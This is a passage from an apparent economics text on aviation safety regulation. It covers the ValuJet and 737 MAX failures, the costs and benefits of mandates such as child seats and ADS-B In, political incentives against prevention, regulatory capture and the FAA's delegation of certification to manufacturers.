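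The NTSB's 1997 report traced the fire to SabreTech, a maintenance contractor that was overhauling other aircraft for ValuJet. Its mechanics had removed old oxygen generators, the canisters that supply passengers' emergency masks and become extremely hot when they go off. Each needed a plastic safety cap over its firing mechanism. The workshop had none, but mechanics signed paperwork stating that the work was complete. Other staff then boxed the generators, labelled them as empty and sent them to ValuJet. The airline's ramp workers loaded them into the hold, even though it was not allowed to carry hazardous cargo.

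The hold had neither a smoke detector nor a fire extinguisher. Its designers had expected any fire to run out of air, but the generators produced oxygen. The NTSB had asked for detectors and extinguishers in such holds after a cargo fire in 1988, and the FAA had refused because it thought the cost outweighed the benefit. The NTSB blamed SabreTech for its handling of the generators, ValuJet for failing to supervise its contractor, and the FAA for not requiring fire protection in the hold.

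Contracting out maintenance is not dangerous in itself. Established carriers do it too, and a workshop that serves many airlines may know more about major overhauls than a new airline's own mechanics. But the airline still needs experienced staff to check the work, and a fast-growing company may not have them. An airline that pockets the saving on maintenance without paying for these checks has cut its safety spending, perhaps without realising it.

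ValuJet was highly profitable in the two years before the crash, so a regulator looking for airlines in financial trouble would have missed it. The case fits Savage's account of inexperienced entrants much better than the theory about financially desperate airlines.

### Lives saved on the road

Counting only deaths in the air leaves out the road deaths avoided when cheaper fares led people to fly instead of drive. McKenzie and Warner estimated that deregulation reduced American car travel by nearly 4 per cent, or 43 billion miles a year, between 1979 and 1985. They estimated that this prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year.

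Rose thinks this estimated shift is implausibly large. With two people in each car, it implies that 86 billion passenger miles a year moved from the roads to the air. Airline traffic grew by only about 140 billion passenger miles between 1975 and 1985, and much of that growth must have been trips that people would not otherwise have made. But even a fifth of the estimated shift would save more than 300 lives a year, well above the 112 people a year killed in US commercial aviation in the early 1990s. If that lower figure is roughly right, competition would have saved lives overall even if it had caused all those aviation deaths.

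The same effect occurred on a lesser scale in small communities. After deregulation, commuter airlines replaced jets on many thin routes. Oster and Zorn estimated that on 60 of these routes the risk of death rose from 0.60 to 0.87 per million trips, after allowing for fewer stops. But the commuter airlines also offered more than twice as many flights, which attracted some people who used to drive. The risk of death by car on those routes was about 2 per million trips.

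### Should babies have their own seats?

A safety rule that makes flying more expensive can shift travellers the other way, from flying to driving. US airlines let children under two travel free on an adult's lap, though a baby is safer in a child seat. The NTSB and the American Academy of Pediatrics wanted to make child seats compulsory, which would require most parents to buy an extra ticket. Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, estimated how many lives the rule would save and how many families could switch to driving before it caused more deaths than it prevented.

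Children under two boarded US airliners about 6.5 million times a year. The average risk of death from 1982 to 2001 was 27.7 per 100 million boardings, or about 1.8 infant deaths a year if babies faced the same risk as everyone else. A child seat can help only in a crash that someone survives, and those crashes accounted for 30 per cent of deaths, or 0.54 a year. Newman and colleagues assumed that a baby in a child seat was half as likely to die in such a crash as other passengers, and that a baby on a lap was 2.5 times as likely to die as one in a seat. These crashes would then kill about 0.68 babies a year if all of them flew on laps and 0.27 if all flew in child seats, so requiring the seats would save about 0.4 lives a year.

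The calculation assumes that a family that gave up flying would drive an extra 300 miles for each boarding it avoided. It starts from the average death rate on American roads, which was 1.5 per 100 million vehicle miles. It cuts that rate by about 70 per cent because parents with a baby in the car tend to be sober and use safer roads, then raises the result by half because their cars carry more people than average. This gives 1.98 road deaths per million avoided boardings. Flying would have led to 0.83 deaths among three family members, so the net increase is 1.15 deaths per million avoided boardings.

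If every family switched, the rule would therefore cause about 7.5 extra deaths a year. The share that would exactly cancel the benefit is

0.405 / (6.5 × 1.15) ≈ 5.4 per cent

The answer depends heavily on how far and how safely the families drive:

| Assumption | Share of families switching at which the rule stops saving lives |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 5.4% |
| 200 extra miles per boarding instead of 300 | 13% |
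| 400 extra miles per boarding | 3.4% |
| Families' driving risk is a fifth of the national average | 12% |
| Families' driving risk equals the national average | 1% |

Newman and colleagues did not estimate how many families would switch to driving. The FAA's 1995 study estimated about 20 per cent, which the NTSB thought was too high. The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) calculated that an extra ticket would raise the cost of an average family's trip by 45 per cent and assumed that 14 per cent of families would drive instead. Over ten years, those families would drive 6.4 billion extra miles, causing 72 deaths, while requiring the extra ticket would save at most one baby.

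The FAA's figure of 14 per cent is an educated guess. Nobody had measured how families respond to the price of a baby's seat, so the FAA based it on how many people already drive trips of each length. The FAA also assumed a higher death rate on the road than Newman and colleagues did. Their lower rate would give about 42 deaths, which still far exceeds the benefit.

Newman and colleagues may have overestimated how many lives the rule would save. The FAA searched 32 years of accidents and found only three babies whom a child seat would have saved, about a quarter of the number implied by the paper's estimate of 0.4 a year. At the FAA's rate, the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented if little more than 1 per cent of families switched to driving. Safer flying also lowers this threshold, because child seats then have fewer deaths to prevent. If the air risk were one-tenth as high, the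 main estimate of the threshold would fall from 5.4 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

The rule looks expensive even if no families switch to driving. Newman and colleagues estimate that it would cost $1.3 billion for each death prevented if a seat costs $200 per round trip. At a value of a statistical life of $14.2 million, the benefits would justify the cost only if a seat cost about $2 per round trip. The FAA favoured a cheaper option, which is to let parents use an empty neighbouring seat for free when the flight isn't full.

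The death of a baby held on an adult's lap in a plane crash makes national news, but nobody can identify the families who died on the road because a fare increase led them to drive. In an editorial on the study, Bishai (2003) warned against trading air tragedies for a larger number of predictable car crashes.

The same arithmetic applies to any rule that raises fares. In the two safer groups of countries, where the risk of death is about 1 in 80 million boardings, halving it would save one life per 160 million boardings. On Newman and colleagues' figures, driving 300 miles instead of flying kills about one person in 1.5 million. A rule that halved the risk of flying would cause more deaths than it prevented if it made more than about 1 per cent of passengers drive instead. The FAA cites an estimate that a 1 per cent fare rise reduces traffic on short routes by 1.74 per cent, so even a small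 increase might lead that many passengers to drive.

Cheap and effective precautions pass this test easily. The 30-cent precaution in the two-airline example prevents one death per 10 million passengers. Adding 30 cents to a $100 fare would deter about 0.5 per cent of short-haul passengers. Even if all the deterred passengers drove instead, the precaution would save about 30 lives in the air for each one lost on the road.

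## Why elected governments may neglect prevention

A government can require every airline to take the 30-cent precaution, even though passengers can't see it. But the politicians who decide this want to be re-elected, and preventing a disaster may be a poor way to win votes.

### Who gets the credit

Suppose a river town has a 5 per cent chance each year of a flood that would do $1 billion of damage, and a $100 million levee would stop it. The levee would save $50 million a year on average, so it would pay for itself in two years. But the mayor has to raise the money now, and there is an 81 per cent chance that no flood will come during her four-year term.

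| What voters see | No flood this term (81%) | Flood this term (19%) |
|---|---|---|
| She builds the levee | Higher taxes and an idle levee | Higher taxes and a dry town |
| She doesn't build it | Lower taxes | A ruined town and a mayor handing out aid |

If voters judge a mayor by what they see, the levee she builds will look like a waste of money about four times out of five. Even if the river rises, many of them won't know how bad the flood would have been without it. The levee may also save the town thirty years later, when somebody else is mayor. Disaster relief earns credit much more easily, because people who lose their homes know they need help and know who sent the cheque.

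A mayor who doesn't build flood defenses takes a political risk. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found that voters punish incumbents after droughts and floods. That gives her a reason to prevent floods, but only those likely to happen before she leaves office.

### What American voters rewarded

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this argument on presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in America's 3,141 counties. They divided federal disaster spending into two groups. Relief was mostly direct payments, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness included flood protection, training for firefighters and planning for earthquakes. They then estimated how each kind of spending affected the vote for the president's party. In simplified form, their model is

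vote share = a × relief + b × preparedness + county effect + year effect + other factors

The county effect controls for places that always lean towards one party, and the year effect controls for national swings. The model therefore tests whether a county supported the president's party more than usual after receiving more money than usual.

Voters rewarded disaster relief but, on average, did not reward preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The federal government still spends between two and fifteen times as much on relief as on prevention, according to estimates collected in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024).

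The reward for relief may be smaller than it looks, because presidents don't hand out relief at random. Garrett and Sobel had earlier attributed nearly half of Federal Emergency Management Agency payments to politics rather than need. If a president sends money to counties where his party is already gaining support, relief will be correlated with extra votes even if it wins none. Spending on preparedness was so small that it might have won a few votes without the effect showing up in the data.

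The $15 figure is also an average over past projects, and further spending may save less per dollar if governments have already built the best ones. The National Institute of Building Sciences, a non-profit that Congress set up, estimated in *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019) that federal mitigation grants save about $6 for each dollar spent, which would still make prevention a bargain.

### Are voters short-sighted?

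Healy and Malhotra call voters "myopic", but several of their explanations for why voters fail to reward prevention could apply even to people who care about the next decade as much as the next month. Voters may prefer a payment to themselves over a levee they share with others. Journalists cover rescues but seldom drainage works. A project's benefits may come under a different president, and nobody can observe the damage it prevented.

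The $7 estimate makes short-sightedness less convincing as the main explanation. If a dollar of preparedness prevents $7 of damage before the next election, even a voter who thinks only four years ahead should want it. It seems more likely that most voters didn't notice the spending. Disasters also strike only some places in any four-year period, so many counties would have had no benefit to notice.

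Voters may also have good reason to be suspicious of spending on prevention. In *Preventing Prevention* (2019), Sean Gailmard and John Patty model voters who reason sensibly but can't tell useful prevention from waste. When a politician builds a levee, for example, these voters can't tell whether the politician knows it is needed or just wants to give a contractor some work.

Some invented figures show how this can discourage honest politicians. Suppose 80 per cent of politicians are honest and build a levee only when the town needs one, which is 30 per cent of the time. The other 20 per cent are in league with contractors and always build. When a voter sees a new levee, the chance that the incumbent is honest falls from 80 per cent to about 55 per cent:

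(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.55

An unknown challenger has an 80 per cent chance of being honest, so the voter should prefer the challenger. An honest mayor who wants another term will therefore not build the levee, even when she knows the town needs it. Once honest mayors stop building levees, any mayor who still builds one is probably corrupt, so the voter's suspicion is justified. Relief doesn't create this problem, because after a flood everyone can see that the town needs help.

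On this account, lecturing voters about the long term would achieve little. They need somebody they trust to tell them which projects are worthwhile.

### What people say about prevention

Survey evidence suggests that voters do not dislike prevention. Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked a national sample of Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. The median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness, a far larger share than the government gives it. More than 60 per cent also supported spending between $2 million and $14 million on a dam that would avoid $20 million of damage in a flood.

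Bechtel and Mannino set out to explain why the public opposes investment in prevention, but Gilens and colleagues read the same figures as evidence of support. The latter seem to be right about the level of support, though supporters may not distinguish well between worthwhile projects and others. A $14 million dam that saves $20 million in one flood is worth building only if the chance of that flood is above 70 per cent.

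Gilens and colleagues ran national surveys in 2021 and 2023, one of them with 2,932 adults. Large majorities wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less money for relief and other programmes. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. Many brought up prevention unprompted, and a majority still favoured it after hearing arguments for putting relief first. Even people who distrusted the government were in favour, which weakens the idea that voters fail to reward prevention because they suspect waste. However, someone can support prevention in general and still distrust a particular project, such as a levee proposed by the mayor.

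These answers could suffer from the same hypothetical bias as surveys about safe flights, because respondents don't have to pay the taxes. Gilens and colleagues therefore looked at real ballot measures on disaster prevention and found that they passed as often as other measures. Only one measure had been polled beforehand, and that poll closely matched the vote. However, campaigners probably choose measures they expect to win, so the pass rate may overstate how popular prevention would be if every worthwhile project went to a vote.

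People can also see exactly what they are choosing when they vote on a ballot measure or answer a survey about a hypothetical candidate, but not when they vote for president. Most people who voted in the elections that Healy and Malhotra studied probably did not know how much the president had spent on flood protection in their county. The two sets of findings are consistent if voters value prevention but rarely learn who provided it. Airline passengers similarly value safety but rarely learn how much each airline does to provide it.

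Politicians may also misjudge their voters. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. When the same researchers told people what their state spent on each, they thought on average that both amounts should be about six times higher. A legislator who thinks prevention is unpopular has no reason to advertise it, and voters then have little chance to show that they support it.

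### Lobbying by industry

Politicians want to please companies as well as voters. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of ten airlines $30 million a year and be worth $2 a year to each of 200 million travellers. The government should adopt the rule, because it is worth $400 million a year and costs $300 million. But each airline has $30 million a year at stake and can afford lobbyists, while few travellers would write to Congress over $2.

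George Stigler based *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) on this imbalance. He argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation and shape it for their benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new trunk airline into the market since 1938. An industry may therefore welcome strict rules that keep out competitors and oppose only those that cost it money.

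Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) explains why the industry doesn't get everything it wants. Peltzman's politician sets a regulated price, p, to maximise political support, M. Support falls as the price rises, because customers get angry, and grows with the industry's profit, π. The politician stops raising the price when

−∂M/∂p = (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp)

which means that a slightly higher price would lose as much support among customers as it gained from the industry. A monopolist would go on until a higher price brought no more profit. At that point the politician would be angering customers and getting nothing from the industry in return, so he stops at a lower price.

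The same reasoning applies to safety if p stands for how lax the rules are. Passengers who never think about maintenance rules won't punish a politician who relaxes them, so the industry should get most of what it asks for. After a major crash, passengers start to think about the rules, and the politician has more to lose by being lax. Under Peltzman's model, safety rules should therefore tighten after disasters and stagnate or loosen in between.

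A crash also creates a new lobby, the bereaved families. They care about a danger that other voters have barely thought about, and they have as much at stake as any company. Reporters want to hear from them, and few politicians will argue with them in public. According to the opening statement at a Senate hearing in March 2025, published by Senator Cantwell's office, "too much of aviation safety in the last several years has been left" to families' advocacy.

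### The 1,500-hour rule

The families of people killed in the Colgan Air crash near Buffalo in February 2009 were especially effective at lobbying Congress. The crash killed 50 people, including one on the ground. When a warning signalled that the aircraft was close to stalling, the captain pulled the nose up instead of lowering it. The families pushed for better-qualified pilots, and Congress passed an aviation safety law the next year.

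Before 2013, airlines could hire a co-pilot with about 250 hours of flying time. Co-pilots now need 1,500 hours, or 1,000 if they have a university degree in aviation, or 750 if they trained in the armed forces. The Colgan captain had more than 3,000 hours and the co-pilot more than 2,000, so both would have met the requirement.

The families' campaign produced a strict rule requiring a minimum number of hours, which the NTSB had not asked for. The NTSB made 25 recommendations after the crash, and its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, told the Senate in February 2026 that the agency had closed ten of them because the FAA's response was unacceptable.

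Supporters of the rule, including the main pilots' union, point out that US passenger airlines went almost 16 years without a major crash after Colgan. But the rule took effect four and a half years into that period. The 2010 law also led to better training in recovering from stalls and new rules on pilots' rest, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the extra hours. European airlines still hire co-pilots with around 200 hours and also have an excellent record.

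Regional airlines argue that the rule makes pilots scarce and expensive without making them better. Many trainees build up their hours by teaching beginners or towing banners in small aircraft, which is poor preparation for flying an airliner in a crew of two. The Pilot Source Study, a project by researchers at several American universities, found that new pilots with fewer hours often did better in airline training than those with more. But the pilots with fewer hours were more likely to come from good university programmes, and doing well in training doesn't necessarily mean having fewer crashes.

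The drawbacks are easier to see. Small towns can lose flights when regional airlines can't find crews, and some of the passengers then drive. The pilots' union also has an interest in the rule, because a pilot shortage raises its members' pay. This doesn't prove that the rule is bad, but the evidence for it is weak given how large its drawbacks are. Any politician who proposed repealing it would have to face the victims' families, and would get the blame for the next crash with an inexperienced co-pilot.

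### The Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter while coming in to land at Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), which summarises the official findings, blames a helicopter route that passed directly beneath the path of landing airliners. The FAA already had data showing repeated close encounters there, and had not acted on warnings from its own local controllers. The Army had failed to notice that its helicopters routinely flew above the permitted height.

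Better equipment could also have prevented the collision. ADS-B Out continually broadcasts an aircraft's position. ADS-B In receives these broadcasts, so it can show pilots where nearby aircraft are and warn them aloud of a possible collision. Since 2020, the FAA has required most aircraft to carry ADS-B Out near busy airports and in most other controlled airspace, but it has never required ADS-B In.

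The jet's older collision-warning system worked as designed, but it does not tell pilots to climb or descend when they are close to the ground. It gave only a general alert about 19 seconds before the collision. In a simulation by the NTSB (2026), an ADS-B In system would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact and given the helicopter's direction, distance and relative height. The helicopter crew, who got no warning, would have had 48 seconds' warning.

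The NTSB has been asking for ADS-B In since February 2008, when the FAA was writing the rule on ADS-B Out. According to the trade publication The Air Current, the FAA left ADS-B In receivers out of the rule because their technical requirements were "not well defined" enough for the economic analysis the law requires. The NTSB asked again after later accidents, including a 2019 collision in Alaska that killed six people.

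The FAA had some reason to be cautious. In 2014 government auditors found that the costs of even ADS-B Out exceeded its benefits by $588 million. But the FAA gave up much of the safety benefit by leaving the receivers optional, because most pilots couldn't receive the broadcasts.

The older collision-warning system had a similar history. The NTSB first called for one in 1969, after a collision in Indiana killed 83 people. Congress ordered airlines to install it in 1987, the year after a collision between an airliner and a small private aircraft over Cerritos, California, killed 82.

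### Two bills and a compromise

The Senate passed the ROTOR Act unanimously in December 2025. The bill would have required ADS-B In on all aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out, and would have stopped military aircraft from routinely switching off their broadcasts near civilian airports. The victims' families, the NTSB and, at first, the Pentagon supported it.

On 24 February 2026, the House of Representatives voted 264 to 133 for the ROTOR Act, one vote short of the two-thirds majority required under the fast-track procedure it used. Days earlier, the Pentagon had withdrawn its support for the bill, citing "significant unresolved budgetary burdens" and risks to security. *Bill on NTSB-recommended aircraft locator systems fails in the House* (Funk, 2026) reports that the main airline association and the groups representing business jets and private pilots backed a rival House bill, the ALERT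 Act. More than 130 Republicans opposed the ROTOR Act, according to OPB's *U.S. House rejects aviation safety bill after Pentagon abruptly withdraws support* (2026). Another 35 members were absent, according to the Washington Examiner's *House fails to pass ROTOR Act after Pentagon raises late objections* (2026).

The ALERT Act covered more of the crash's causes than the ROTOR Act but was weaker on receivers. In a line-by-line comparison, the NTSB objected that the ALERT Act required only certain aircraft to carry equipment "capable" of receiving the signals, rather than requiring pilots to use it. A committee would negotiate the details, and the FAA's final rule would have to follow its recommendations. A related committee on collision-warning systems had places for industry, manufacturers and unions but none for the NTSB. Companies that would pay for a rule would therefore help write it,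 which is consistent with Stigler's account of regulation.

But the House soon changed the industry's version. Two days after the vote, the NTSB told House leaders that it could not support the ALERT Act, and the families said the same. A month later, a House committee amended the bill to require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 (AIN, 2026), and the NTSB dropped its objection. The House passed the amended bill 396 to 10 on 14 April.

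The families were still unhappy. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*, they warned that the bill relied on technology that was not ready to install, so companies would ask for exemptions and Congress would face pressure to delay the deadline. Private aircraft owners fared better because the bill banned airports from using ADS-B broadcasts to charge landing fees, despite the airports' strong opposition, according to AAAE's *House Passes ALERT Act with PAPA Provisions* (2026). The ban helps a well-organised group but does nothing to prevent collisions, except perhaps by making owners more willing to broadcast.

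Cost was the main objection to requiring receivers. Homendy told Congress that American Airlines had fitted them to more than 300 Airbus A321s for about $50,000 per aircraft. If each aircraft makes 1,500 flights a year with 150 passengers, the cost spread over ten years is about 2 cents per passenger per flight. Private pilots can buy a portable receiver that works with an iPad for about $400.

By a rough calculation, fitting receivers to all of the about 7,000 airliners and 200,000 private aircraft in the United States at these prices would cost around $430 million. At a VSL of $14.2 million, the receivers would need to prevent about 30 deaths to be worth buying. Homendy testified that the collisions and near-collisions the NTSB had investigated since 2008 had killed 281 people, or about 16 a year. If deaths continued at that rate, the receivers would have to prevent about one in five of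 them over ten years.

| Average cost per airliner | Total cost | Deaths it must prevent | Share of expected deaths over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $430 million | 30 | 19% |
| $200,000 | $1.5 billion | 104 | 67% |
| $500,000 | $3.6 billion | 252 | More than all of them |

The airlines' objection is therefore reasonable if most aircraft cost much more to equip than an A321. Nobody knows whether they do, because engineers haven't yet designed systems for every type. The calculation leaves out military aircraft, maintenance and the value of the aircraft that a collision destroys. But it suggests that portable receivers for private aircraft are excellent value, while expensive changes to airliner cockpits might not be.

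The leaders of the House and Senate transport committees did not agree on the civilian rules until November 2026, and they left the military rules open (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). Families, pilots and safety officials gathered at the Capitol the same day to demand a law before the end of the year.

The committees announced a full agreement on 7 December. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) describes the terms. Every aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out, including military aircraft, would also need a working ADS-B In system by 31 December 2031. Military aircraft could no longer stop broadcasting on routine or training flights, or when carrying officials, but would keep an exemption for special missions. The FAA would have to review helicopter routes across the country.

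Most of the organised groups got something. Daleo's *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (2026) reports that larger aircraft would need systems built into the cockpit, as the pilots' union wanted, while some others could use portable devices. The Pentagon kept part of its exemption. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell, a sponsor of the Act, thanked the families for "their tireless advocacy".

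The ROTOR Act already had a 2031 deadline when a Senate committee approved it in October 2025. The deadline stayed the same through a year of bargaining, so operators were left with less time to meet it. When the agreement was announced, both chambers still had to vote on it as part of a larger package, and 47 of the NTSB's 50 recommendations from the collision remained open. If the agreement becomes law, the deadline will fall almost 24 years after the NTSB first asked for the receivers.

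## Independent certification and who controls the inspector

A law requiring a safety device achieves little unless someone competent checks that each aircraft has the device and that it works. In the US, the FAA is responsible for these checks, but manufacturers' employees carry out many of them on its behalf.

### From design to delivery

A new airliner needs three approvals before it can carry passengers.

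| Approval | What it covers | Who grants it for the 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design of a model | The FAA, relying partly on findings by Boeing employees |
| Production certificate | The factory and its quality checks | The FAA |
| Airworthiness certificate | One finished aircraft | Boeing employees acting for the FAA, since 20 July 2026 |

To get a type certificate, the manufacturer must show that its design meets published standards. One standard limits how often the aircraft's systems may fail, and the limit is stricter for failures with worse results. A "major" failure, which makes the crew's job noticeably harder, may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" one may happen once in 10 million hours, and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion.

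Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from the accident record. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failed systems caused roughly a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators guessed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided that rate among them.

Nobody can check such a figure by flying the aircraft. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion flight hours without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the aircraft meets the limit. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Boeing's test programme for the MAX 10, the largest 737, flew a little over 2,000 hours. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts and from assumptions about how pilots will react. An inspector has to understand those assumptions to challenge the result.

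A variant of an existing aircraft gets an amended type certificate. When the FAA approved the MAX 7 in August 2026, it also updated Boeing's Production Limitation Record, which, according to the FAA (2026), authorises Boeing to begin producing the aircraft. Each aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. After delivery, the FAA continues to audit the factory and can order repairs or ground the fleet.

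### What a minimum standard buys

A minimum standard lets passengers benefit from a precaution they can't see, such as the 30-cent one in the two-airline example. If the FAA requires the precaution and checks for it, both airlines can raise their fares by 30 cents without losing customers to each other. Passengers with a VSL above $3 million gain, while those with a lower VSL pay for safety they would rather do without.

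The certificate shows that an aircraft passed, but not by how much. It therefore doesn't help people who want more safety than the minimum, and a manufacturer still gets little reward for exceeding the standard.

Certification also has large fixed costs, which reduce the choice of aircraft. Suppose approving a new model costs $1 billion, and each aircraft makes 1,500 flights a year for 25 years with 150 passengers on board. If the manufacturer sells 2,000 aircraft, the cost is about 9 cents per passenger per flight. If it sells 100, the cost is $1.78. A small manufacturer with a good design may never recover the money.

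Strict rules for new designs can keep old designs in production. When a manufacturer amends an existing certificate, it can often leave unchanged parts of the aircraft under older rules. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX still lacks the integrated system that newer airliners use to show crews which warning matters most. Strict rules can also delay new models. Boeing began testing the MAX 7 in 2018, and airlines waited eight years for it. Some of that time was spent fixing a real fault. According to Boeing (2026), flight tests uncovered a problem with the engine anti-ice system that required a redesign.

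### Money, promotion and politics

An inspector may go easy on a company because it pays her, because her agency has a duty to help the industry grow, or because politicians want a particular answer. These pressures need different remedies.

The FAA doesn't depend on Boeing for its budget, which comes mostly from taxes on tickets and fuel and from general taxation. Its European counterpart, EASA, charges manufacturers fees, but manufacturers can't take their business to a more lenient regulator. The source of the money seems to matter less than whether the company can choose its inspector or punish her for bad news. Boeing employees who act for the FAA are in a weaker position, because Boeing pays their salaries and can affect their careers.

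The 1958 law that created the FAA gave it a duty, since removed, to promote aviation as well as regulate it. The ValuJet crash in May 1996 made the combination look indefensible. That February, FAA staff had suggested in an internal memo that the agency consider making ValuJet reapply for its certificate. After the crash, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña publicly vouched for the airline's safety. In June, the FAA announced that its inspectors had found serious deficiencies, and ValuJet stopped flying for more than three months.

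Peña asked Congress to make safety the FAA's primary mission, and in October 1996 Congress removed the agency's duty to promote aviation. In their report on the bill, legislators explained that they wanted to address a public perception of conflict and did not intend to change the agency's organisation or functions. The law still requires the FAA's administrator to encourage the development of civil aeronautics, but now also its safety. This change of wording probably had little effect on how inspectors behaved. Regulatory capture can happen without a legal duty to promote an industry, because officials who deal with the same few companies every day may come to see things their way.

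Political pressure can make an inspector laxer or stricter. On 5 October 2018 the president signed a law that told the FAA to make fuller use of delegation, and 24 days later the first MAX crashed. After the second crash in March 2019, Boeing's chief executive called President Trump to vouch for the aircraft. Most other major regulators had grounded it by the time Trump announced that the United States would too. The FAA attributed its decision to new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage, so it isn't clear how much the call mattered. Pressure for stricter oversight came in 2024, when *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, criticized the agency for permissive policies.

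Insulating the agency completely from politics would not obviously be an improvement. Congress rewrote the certification rules after the 737 MAX crashes, and an agency that could ignore Congress could have ignored those reforms.

### Why the FAA lets companies inspect themselves

For decades the FAA has relied on private individuals to help with certification. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a company runs a unit of its own employees who make findings on the FAA's behalf. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA". Individual designees had dealt more directly with FAA engineers before the ODA, but under it the company selected and managed them.

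Delegation gives the FAA access to experts the government would struggle to hire, since the people who best understand a flight-control system are usually those who designed it or work alongside the designers. Boeing also needs thousands of routine approvals, and delegating checks on items such as seat fittings gives FAA engineers time to examine new flight-control systems.

Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. If that is an annual cost, it comes to about $2 for each passenger on a US airline. At a value of a statistical life of $14.2 million, the extra staff would have to prevent about 127 deaths a year to justify the cost. The two MAX crashes killed 346 people, so the staff would have to prevent a disaster on that scale every two years and nine months, which seems very unlikely.

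At the same cost per head, hiring only 500 specialist engineers would cost $90 million a year, which would be worth it if they prevented one such disaster every 55 years. The FAA could leave the seat fittings to Boeing and have these engineers examine anything new that could bring down an aircraft.

Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members in the late 2010s, and the FAA office that oversaw it had a little over 40 staff. This ratio is a problem because the employees' duty to the FAA can conflict with their employer's deadlines. In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39 per cent of the employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences if they reported it. A manager can put pressure on an employee without ordering her to lie, for example by asking why an approval is taking so long when she knows that her employer decides her pay rises.

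### How the 737 MAX got through

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Its larger engines sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high.

Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required it. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff noted that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact".

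Boeing later allowed MCAS to move the tail stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, but the system still relied on a single sensor. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", which allowed it to happen about once in 100,000 flight hours. One sensor could plausibly meet that limit, but not the stricter limit for a hazardous or catastrophic failure. If two sensors fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. MCAS would therefore have been far safer if it had compared two sensors and switched itself off when they disagreed.

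The rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and reacting within about four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. After an investigation, the House of Representatives' transport committee reported in 2020 that several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test and didn't tell the agency.

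According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA at first let Boeing's unit manage 28 of the 737 MAX project's 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 had handed over 79 of 91. In 2019, experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and been too little involved in certifying it, to judge it independently.

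Even without delegation, the FAA might have missed the fault, because its engineers would still have depended on Boeing to tell them what MCAS did. Boeing's failure to tell FAA training officials about the more powerful version later led to a criminal case. The FAA's own calculations were also badly wrong. After the first crash, its staff estimated that without a fix the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which they expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. Spread over 30 years of flying, that implies little more than a 1 per cent chance that any of the 350 or so aircraft in service would crash in the months between the first crash and the second. The FAA therefore sent pilots instructions and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

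The estimate assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to cope with a faulty activation. So the government's inspectors made much the same mistake about pilots as Boeing had, even though Boeing did not pay them. Independence from Boeing would not have corrected the assumption, but testing it on ordinary airline crews might have.

### The 2020 reform

Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each member of a manufacturer's certification unit and assign advisers from its own staff to the unit's members. Managers who interfere with the members' work face penalties. Manufacturers have to disclose systems that can move the flight controls without pilot input. The FAA can't delegate decisions on new safety-critical features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

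The FAA still delegates certification work, but it keeps more of the difficult parts for itself. It reports that its staff did or directly reviewed significant work for the MAX 7's approval, including flight controls, safety assessments, crew alerts and other new or complex features.

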